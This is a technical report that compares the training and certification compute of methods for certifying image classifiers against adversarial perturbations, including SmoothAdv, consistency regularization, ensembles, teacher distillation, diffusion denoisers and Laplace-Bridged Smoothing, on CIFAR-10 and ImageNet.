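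Pre-training adds more runs to a project. Salman and colleagues trained 16 networks on ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, one for each combination of noise level and attack radius, and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. One pre-training run takes about 3.7 times as many passes as a SmoothAdv run on CIFAR-10 with two noise samples and ten steps (own arithmetic). The best certified accuracy rose from 73% to 80% at radius 0.25 and from 58% to 62% at radius 0.5, but by at most one percentage point at radii of 1 and above.

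Jeong and Shin count four hyperparameters (settings the experimenter must choose) for SmoothAdv, four for MACER and two for consistency regularization. MACER's four are the number of noise samples, the penalty weight λ, the cutoff γ and the sharpening constant β. Its λ needs checking at each noise level. On MNIST at σ = 1, Jeong and Shin had to lower it from 16 to 6 before training succeeded. Consistency regularization has λ and the number of noise samples. Two samples are nearly always enough, so only λ is left to tune.

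The size of a full grid grows exponentially with the number of settings being tuned. Trying three values of one setting takes three runs per noise level, while trying three values for each of four settings takes 81.

### Do tuned settings carry over to another network?

Jeong and Shin tested whether the search for settings has to be repeated for a new architecture. They applied the SmoothAdv settings that worked best for ResNet-110 at σ = 0.5 to two smaller networks, ResNet-20 and DenseNet-40, and compared them with a fixed default not tuned for any of the three networks. The default uses eight noise samples and an attack radius of 1, and the tuned settings use two samples and a radius of 2. Both use ten attack steps. The table gives the average certified radius (ACR).

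| Training | ResNet-110 | ResNet-20 | DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.525 | 0.524 | 0.494 |
| SmoothAdv, default settings | 0.689 | 0.692 | 0.671 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned for ResNet-110 | 0.717 | 0.682 | 0.659 |
| MACER | 0.691 | 0.661 | 0.641 |
| Consistency regularization, λ = 20 | 0.737 | 0.699 | 0.679 |

The tuned settings raised ACR by 0.028 on ResNet-110 but lowered it by 0.010 on ResNet-20 and by 0.012 on DenseNet-40. Jeong and Shin conclude that SmoothAdv may need further tuning on a new network, but that λ = 20 transfers very well.

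The certified accuracies suggest that the larger attack radius in the tuned settings has much the same effect on both networks. On ResNet-20, the tuned settings cut accuracy on unattacked images from 63.0% to 50.8% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 21.3% to 27.2%. On ResNet-110, the same change cut the first from 64.4% to 53.1% and raised the second from 21.8% to 29.1%. However, the balance of gains and losses that yields a higher ACR does not carry over. A developer who cares about large radii could have kept the tuned settings, which also need only a quarter of the default's compute.

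Consistency regularization leads on both smaller networks, but only by 0.007 and 0.008 over the default SmoothAdv settings. These are single runs, so leads this small may be due to chance. More usefully, it did this with no search on the new networks and 300 passes per image instead of 9,200.

### Ensembles multiply the bill by their size

Horváth and colleagues build ensembles by averaging the outputs of networks that share an architecture and training method and differ only in their random seed. Training an ensemble of 3 to 10 networks takes 3 to 10 times as much compute as training one. These ensembles had an average certified radius 5% to 21% higher than that of their best member, and the highest values were 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet.

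Averaging helps because the networks do not all make mistakes on the same noisy copies. Let ζ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the outputs of two networks vary together. With k networks, the variance of the gap between the top class and a rival is

(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k

times the variance for one network. A smaller variance makes the top class win more of the votes, provided it was ahead on average. As k grows the factor falls towards ζ, and k networks achieve a share of 1 − 1/k of the total possible reduction, whatever ζ is. Three networks give two thirds of it and ten give nine tenths (own derivation). Going from three to ten therefore more than triples the training for less than a quarter of the benefit, at least as measured by variance.

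A large ensemble can take less compute to train than one elaborate model per noise level if each network in the ensemble needs little. Ten networks trained with consistency regularization at each of three noise levels take 9,000 passes per image in total, slightly fewer than the three selected SmoothAdv models (own arithmetic).

Certifying an ensemble takes more compute than training it, because every noisy copy has to be run through every member. Horváth and colleagues reduce this compute in two ways. For a radius fixed in advance, they draw noisy copies in stages and stop once the result is clear, which cut the average certification time by a factor of up to 55. They also run a few members first and run the rest only if the first few give different predictions.

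At the full 55-fold saving, certifying an input with ten networks would take less than a fifth of the computation that the standard procedure needs with one. The computation saved would offset the nine additional consistency runs after about 5,000 certified inputs (own arithmetic). This is a best case, and the comparison favors ensembles because a single network can use staged sampling too. The saving also doesn't apply when the aim is to find the largest radius for each image, as when measuring ACR.

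### Choosing the noise level for each image

A project might not need a separate classifier for each noise level if one system could pick a suitable level for each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* adds a network, the variance estimator, that picks the level from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Sun and colleagues prove that the usual guarantee still holds as long as the chosen level is constant within the certified radius. To ensure this, they also smooth the estimator, and the final radius is the smaller of the estimator's and the classifier's.

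Training has four parts.

1. Estimate the certified radius of every training image at each noise level on the list, using 100 noisy copies, and record which level gives the largest.
2. Train the estimator to predict the best level, with a consistency loss on two noisy copies.
3. Run the trained estimator on the images that the classifier will be tuned on.
4. Fine-tune the classifier on those images with the noise levels the estimator chose.

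Sun and colleagues report the cost on RTX 4090 cards. For ImageNet runs that used several cards, we calculated the figures by multiplying the number of cards by the elapsed time.

| Component | CIFAR-10, GPU-hours | ImageNet, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best noise level for each image | 6.0 | 5,402 |
| Training the estimator | 2.5 | 504 |
| Estimating noise levels for fine-tuning | 1.5 | 9.9 |
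| Fine-tuning the classifier | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Total, each part once | 11.0 | 5,921 |

The main CIFAR-10 experiments ran the first two parts twice, which brings the total to 19.5 GPU-hours. For ImageNet, the paper reports a total of 115.8 hours, but this is elapsed time with up to 128 GPUs running in parallel. The total in GPU-hours is about 50 times as large.

Over 90% of the ImageNet compute goes to finding the best noise levels, because every noisy copy passes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. Both came pretrained, so the table leaves out the compute used to train them. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that using only 20% of the training images hardly changed the results. If that held on ImageNet, the total would fall to about 1,200 GPU-hours (own arithmetic). Smaller estimators also did about as well on CIFAR-10, but adding 0.75 to the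 list of noise levels lowered certified accuracy at every radius reported.

The system only partly replaces several fixed noise levels. On ImageNet, it covers the whole range of radii, but a fixed noise level does better at each end. The fine-tuned version certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. The pretrained classifier certifies 64.4% and 0% with σ fixed at 0.5, and 47.8% and 24.0% with σ fixed at 1. On CIFAR-10, the system is 12 points behind the best fixed level at radius 0.5 and 2 points ahead at radius 2.

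It also saves no training in this comparison, because the fixed-noise baselines all use the same pretrained denoiser and classifier and needed no separate runs. Sun and colleagues also describe a version that sends each image to one of several expert classifiers, each suited to one noise level. This version still requires training the experts, and the estimator as well.

A project that starts from scratch may do better with one well-chosen noise level. A single ResNet-110 trained with consistency regularization at σ = 0.5 and λ = 10 certifies 50.9% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 29.4% at radius 1.25, compared with 45.3% and 17.8% for the fine-tuned dual system. The dual system used 10,000 noisy copies for certification instead of 100,000, but that explains little of a gap this large at these radii.

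### A worked total for CIFAR-10

The table adds up the training for three noise levels, with and without a small search. All the figures were calculated for this report, and the hours assume the P100 speed of about 1,540 training passes per second. The search over all four SmoothAdv settings tries both attacks, 2 and 10 steps, attack radii of 1 and 2, and 2 and 4 noise samples.

| Method and search | Runs | Training passes per image | P100 hours |
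|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency regularization, no search | 3 | 900 | 8 |
| Consistency regularization, three values of λ | 9 | 2,700 | 24 |
| SmoothAdv, selected settings, no search | 3 | 9,200 | 83 |
| SmoothAdv, selected settings, three attack radii | 9 | 27,600 | 249 |
| SmoothAdv, two values of all four settings | 48 | 108,000 | 974 |
| SmoothAdv, m = 1 and T = 2, no search | 3 | 1,050 | 9 |
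| SmoothAdv, m = 1 and T = 2, three attack radii | 9 | 3,150 | 28 |

Without a search, SmoothAdv takes about ten times as much compute as consistency regularization. The ratio stays the same if each method tunes one setting with three values. It rises to 60 if the developer tries two values of every setting that matters, because consistency regularization then needs only six runs and 1,800 passes. The last two rows show that with one noise sample and two attack steps, SmoothAdv takes nearly the same compute as consistency regularization. These settings already gave most of SmoothAdv's gain in certified accuracy.

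Testing the networks can take more computation than training them. Certifying all 10,000 test images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes as much computation as 6,700 training passes per training image, or 22 complete training runs with consistency regularization. If a project certifies its three final networks this way, training and certification together take about 20,900 passes per training image with consistency regularization and 29,200 with SmoothAdv, so a tenfold difference in training computation becomes a 1.4-fold difference in the total (own arithmetic). During a search, developers can avoid most of the certification work by comparing candidates on a few hundred held-out images with far fewer noisy copies.

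## Can the cost be avoided by reusing robust models or skipping noise training?

Training a new network to imitate one that is already robust can save some training, but the published eightfold speedup excludes the robust network's own training and is measured against a slow baseline. Placing a denoiser in front of an existing classifier moves the computation to pre-training and inference, and a 2025 contrastive method moves almost all of it to pre-training. A method from April 2026 eliminates noise training, but its certificates do not appear to be valid.

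### Copying a robust teacher

Vaishnavi and colleagues designed Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT) for companies that regularly replace a deployed network with a newer architecture and would otherwise repeat the robust training each time. CRT uses the existing robust network as the teacher and the new network as the student.

1. Add one draw of Gaussian noise to each image in the batch.
2. Run the teacher and the student on the same noisy images.
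3. Compute the ℓ2 distance between their two lists of class probabilities for each image.
4. Update the student's weights to reduce the average distance, leaving the teacher unchanged.

The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, not the labels, and CRT adds no settings to tune. In each epoch, each image takes one training pass for the student and one forward pass for the teacher, or 1.33 training passes if the networks are the same size. Over CRT's 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, that is about 267 training passes per image, slightly fewer than the 300 for consistency regularization, which needs no teacher (own arithmetic).

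The method's theoretical motivation is a short inequality. Let S be the average probability that the student gives to the correct class under noise, and T the teacher's. Then

S ≥ −(T − S),

because the right-hand side equals S − T and T cannot be negative. Vaishnavi and colleagues conclude that closing the gap between teacher and student raises S, and with it the certified radius.

The inequality is true but says very little. If T is 0.9 and S is 0.85, it guarantees only that S is at least −0.05. At a perfect match, it guarantees that S is at least 0, which is true of any probability. It also gives no reason to choose a robust teacher, since T is fixed and reducing T − S just means raising S. A more useful statement is

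S ≥ T − |T − S|.

Under this version, if a teacher's average probability is 0.9 and the student matches it to within 0.05, the student's average probability is at least 0.85 (own derivation). Even this bound applies to softmax probabilities, while the certificate depends on votes, so the case for CRT rests on experiments.

### What the eightfold speedup leaves out

On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Vaishnavi and colleagues trained three newer architectures with CRT and compared them with networks trained directly with SmoothMix, which trains on points between an image and its attacked version. The teacher, a ResNet-110 trained with SmoothMix, had an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.550.

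| Network | Gaussian augmentation, hours | SmoothMix, hours | CRT, hours | Gaussian augmentation, ACR | SmoothMix, ACR | CRT, ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 4.55 | 45.21 | 4.80 | 0.474 | 0.516 | 0.558 |
| DLA | 3.08 | 35.60 | 3.46 | 0.521 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| RegNetX | 3.05 | 15.39 | 3.44 | 0.487 | 0.538 | 0.564 |
| All three | 10.68 | 96.21 | 11.70 | – | – | – |

CRT was about eight times faster than SmoothMix on average and took only 10% longer than Gaussian augmentation, while reaching a clearly higher ACR. Based on the number of passes each method needs, CRT should be about five times faster than SmoothMix (own arithmetic). The measured speedup is larger because SmoothMix ran unusually slowly on ResNeXt-29 and DLA.

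Part of the students' ACR advantage over SmoothMix comes from the training schedule. The students trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128 images, and the SmoothMix networks for 150 epochs in batches of 256. When Vaishnavi and colleagues retrained the SmoothMix networks on the students' schedule, their ACRs rose to 0.528, 0.559 and 0.547. DLA then did slightly better with SmoothMix than with CRT.

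The 11.70 hours exclude the teacher, which took 18.98 hours to train. Including it reduces the speedup for the three networks from 8.2 times to 3.1 times. With only one student, training the teacher and a ResNeXt-29 takes about half as long as training ResNeXt-29 with SmoothMix, but training the teacher and a RegNetX takes 22.4 hours, compared with 15.4 hours for RegNetX with SmoothMix (own arithmetic).

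A company that already has a robust network at the right noise level can use it as the teacher, so it is reasonable not to count the teacher's training. A student can also serve as the teacher for another network. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained ResNeXt-29, DLA and RegNetX in a chain, each from the one before, and got ACRs of 0.558, 0.570 and 0.559, so robustness did not fade over three generations. However, a project that uses three noise levels would normally need a teacher for each.

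Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that developers without a teacher train a small one. They trained a ResNet-20 with SmoothMix and used it to teach a ResNet-110. The two runs together took 10.07 hours, about half the time of training the ResNet-110 directly, but ACR fell from 0.550 to 0.540. Consistency regularization looks better on both time and ACR. It would take about 7.2 hours at the speed of their Gaussian baseline (own arithmetic), and they measured an ACR of 0.552 for it on the same network.

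If a teacher is available, CRT improves on consistency regularization mainly by raising ACR, not by speeding up training. The three newer networks had ACRs of 0.528, 0.547 and 0.534 when trained directly with consistency regularization. They reached 0.557, 0.565 and 0.558, for about the same computation, as students of a ResNet-110 trained with consistency regularization. The longer schedule may account for about 0.01 of each gain, judging by its effect on SmoothMix.

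How to choose a teacher is less clear. Vaishnavi and colleagues trained ResNet-20 teachers with three methods, and in their table the teacher with the highest ACR (SmoothAdv, 0.531) produced the ResNet-110 student with the lowest (0.519). This contradicts their report that the least robust teacher, trained with MACER, also produced the least robust student, since that student reached 0.528. These are single runs, so the order may be partly due to chance.

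### On ImageNet, the student stays at the teacher's level

Vaishnavi and colleagues also tested CRT on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, with 500 test images.

| Teacher and its training | Student | Teacher's ACR | Student's ACR | ACR of the student's architecture trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SmoothAdv | ResNet-50 | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| ResNet-18, SmoothMix | ResNet-50 | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |
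| ResNet-18, MACER | ResNet-50 | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothMix | RegNetX-4.0G | 0.799 | 0.788 | 0.877 |

Vaishnavi and colleagues conclude that CRT remains effective on ImageNet because the students match their teachers. But the ResNet-50 taught by the SmoothAdv model has a 17% lower ACR than one trained directly with SmoothAdv. Its ACR is also lower than the 0.733 that Jeong and Shin measured for Gaussian augmentation with the same architecture and noise level. Gaussian augmentation needs no teacher and takes less computation. The two papers' results seem comparable, since they report ACRs of 0.820 and 0.825 for direct SmoothAdv training.

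Even when the teacher is a full ResNet-50 rather than a small network, as in the last row, the newer student ends up 10% below what direct training achieves. Companies replace a network to benefit from a better architecture, but this student gained nothing from its newer one.

The saving would also be much smaller on ImageNet. SmoothAdv takes 1.7 training passes per image there, and CRT takes between 1 and 1.33, depending on the teacher's size. Both train for 90 epochs, so CRT would be 1.25 to 1.7 times faster, before counting the teacher's own training (own arithmetic). The eightfold speedup therefore applies only to CIFAR-10 and to a baseline that uses many passes.

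### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

CRT still trains the new classifier on noisy images. A denoiser could make this unnecessary by removing most of the noise before the classifier receives the image. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

In their 2020 work on denoised smoothing, Salman and colleagues moved the noise training from the classifier to denoisers trained specifically for smoothing. They nearly matched Gaussian augmentation when they had full access to the classifier, but not when they could only query it.

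Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, also avoided this training. They denoised each noisy copy with a single pass through a public diffusion model, then gave the result to an off-the-shelf classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise of many strengths, so one model serves every noise level. They certified 71% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. At radius 3, they certified only 13%, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

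The developer has nothing to train, but someone else had to pre-train both large networks. Inference also takes more compute, because every noisy copy has to pass through the denoiser. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* reports that certifying an ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies took 3 minutes and 52 seconds with a diffusion denoiser on one A800 graphics card. A conventional smoothed classifier would need about 8 seconds (own arithmetic).

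On CIFAR-10, certification took 52 seconds per image with the denoiser and 4 seconds without it. Using the denoiser to certify about 200 images therefore adds about 2.7 hours, which is as long as a training run with consistency regularization would take on a P100, a much older card (own arithmetic). A denoiser can save compute overall only if the classifier certifies few inputs.

### Why a 2025 method trains the classifier again

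The denoiser's mistakes give the classifier a new kind of unfamiliar input. If ε is the noise in units of σ and ε̂ is the diffusion model's estimate of it, the denoised image is

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

Any error in the estimate stays in the image, multiplied by the noise level. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* measured the distance between clean and denoised versions of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grew steadily with σ. A classifier trained on clean images has not learned to handle these distortions.

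The paper rejects training the diffusion model with a different loss because it would take too much computation. Instead, it fine-tunes the classifier on denoised images that are especially hard to classify. For each training image, the program draws random noise, runs the noisy image through the denoiser and classifier, and shifts the noise one step in the direction that raises the classification loss. It then denoises the image again with the altered noise and trains the classifier on the result.

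The table compares this approach with simpler ones for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Each entry is the best certified accuracy across noise levels. The denoiser results use 500 test images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The Gaussian augmentation row shows Jeong and Shin's results on the full test set, and the consistency regularization row shows their best results as Carlini and colleagues list them.

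| Training of the classifier | Denoiser | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | no | 61.2% | 42.8% | 32.5% | 22.0% |
| Consistency regularization | no | 68.8% | 58.1% | 48.5% | 37.8% |
| Clean images only | yes | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% |
| Fine-tuned on denoised images | yes | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Fine-tuned on damaging denoised images | yes | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

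When the classifiers are the same size, using a denoiser without further training works about as well as Gaussian augmentation and clearly worse than consistency regularization. Carlini and colleagues got much higher results on CIFAR-10, such as 77% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, but they relied on an 87-million-parameter classifier pre-trained on a larger data set. Their results also improved by 2 to 3 points when they fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images.

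On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 1 was 64% after training on damaging images and 59% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the test used only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of about 5 points (own arithmetic).

Researchers disagree about which denoised images are worth training on. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) warns that a denoised image sometimes no longer resembles its class. Training on such an image with the original label harms the classifier. The 2025 method deliberately searches for large distortions, so its step must be small enough to preserve the image's content.

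Fine-tuning also reintroduces training computation. For each image, the 2025 method runs the denoiser forward twice and backward once, in addition to 1.7 training passes for the classifier (own arithmetic). On ImageNet, the denoiser has six times as many parameters as the classifier, so most of the computation goes to a network the method doesn't change. The paper doesn't report training hours, but it limits the search to one step on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because more steps would lengthen training considerably.

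### Moving the work to pre-training

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (ICLR 2025) avoids the slow denoiser by training a single network to handle noise and classify in one pass. Pre-training uses no labels. It adds the same noise to an image at two neighbouring strengths and trains a vision transformer to represent both copies similarly, but differently from other images. A second loss does the same for two altered versions of the clean image, such as versions with different crops and colours.

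The method then fine-tunes the network separately for each noise level, with a loss based on consistency regularization. It therefore still includes noise training, after a much longer preparatory stage.

Each pre-training image needs four forward passes and two backward passes, which take as much compute as 2.7 training passes. The table shows the totals for three noise levels (own calculations).

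| Dataset | Images processed in pre-training | Equivalent epochs | Pre-training passes per training image | Fine-tuning passes | Consistency regularization from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 614 million | 12,300 | 32,800 | 600 | 900 |
| ImageNet | 2.5 billion | 1,900 | 5,100 | 900 | 540 |

In total, the method takes 37 times as many passes as consistency regularization on CIFAR-10 and 11 times as many on ImageNet. The difference in computation is probably even larger on CIFAR-10, because the 90-million-parameter transformer is far bigger than a ResNet-110. Developers who can reuse a pre-trained model avoid most of this computation, but on ImageNet even the fine-tuning takes more passes than training from scratch with consistency regularization.

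The extra compute brought larger improvements on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The 90-million-parameter model certified 63% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 28% at radius 2, compared with 50% and 24% for consistency regularization. A 177-million-parameter model reached 64% and 33%. On CIFAR-10, the method was 1.4 points ahead at radius 1 and half a point behind at radius 0.75, and the half-point difference is too small to detect with 500 test images.

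These comparisons also change the architecture, so they do not isolate the effect of pre-training. The researchers found it hard to train a transformer from scratch with the consistency loss. Vaishnavi and colleagues had the same difficulty on CIFAR-10, where a transformer trained this way reached an ACR of 0.416, compared with 0.552 for ResNet-110. Pre-training may therefore partly compensate for a weakness that the convolutional networks do not have.

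The method adds little inference time on ImageNet. With 100,000 noisy copies, the 90-million-parameter model took 53 seconds to certify an image, compared with 80 seconds for a conventional smoothed classifier, though it was faster because its software was faster. On CIFAR-10, the method took 16 seconds instead of 4.

### Certifying a network trained only on clean images

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), proposed by Lin and colleagues, uses neither noise training nor a denoiser. It also uses a calculation to replace the many runs of the network on noisy copies of an image that certification normally requires. For each image, LBS works as follows.

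1. Run the clean image through the network once and compute how the last hidden layer responds to small changes in each pixel.
2. Treat the network as linear around the image, so that Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes a Gaussian spread in the class scores. Add some spread for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
3. Convert this spread into a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of probabilities that sum to 1. The conversion formula is called the Laplace bridge.
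4. Draw 100,000 lists, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and use the count to compute a lower bound on pA and a radius.

The draws in step 4 are fast because they do not involve the network. Certification time fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. The table shows the certified accuracies Lin and colleagues report for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

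| Training | Certification | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Noisy copies | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian augmentation | Noisy copies | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Clean images | LBS | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

The top and bottom rows contradict each other about the same network. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 requires the network to classify at least 97.7% of noisy copies correctly. According to LBS, it does so for 75.2% of the test images. But when Lin and colleagues ran the network on actual noisy copies, they could confirm a majority for the correct class on only 8.4% of images. The LBS bound on pA must therefore be too high for about two thirds of the test images (own arithmetic).

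The likely cause is the linear approximation in step 2, which Lin and colleagues justify for small noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of 28, and the network may behave quite differently that far away. Neither their theorem nor the confidence interval in step 4 accounts for the error of this approximation. The theorem bounds the error of converting to a Dirichlet distribution, provided the spread in the class scores is small, and the interval covers only the randomness of the Dirichlet draws.

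LBS might still be robust as a classifier, but the smoothing theorem would not prove it, because the theorem applies to one fixed base classifier averaged over noise and LBS constructs a new linear approximation for every input. There is also reason to doubt its robustness in practice, because its predictions depend heavily on the network's scores for the clean image. Carlini and colleagues note that modern classifiers often have almost no accuracy under attacks of length 0.5, the radius at which LBS certifies 81% of images.

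Noise training slightly lowers the certified accuracy that LBS reports. Lin and colleagues explain that it increases the spread of the class scores and makes the approximation less accurate. But the same training raises accuracy on actual noisy copies from 8.4% to 63.4%, so the network that handles noise far worse gets the better LBS score. A simple further test would be to attack the certified images within their stated radii, since a single successful attack would disprove that image's certificate. Lin and colleagues report no such test.
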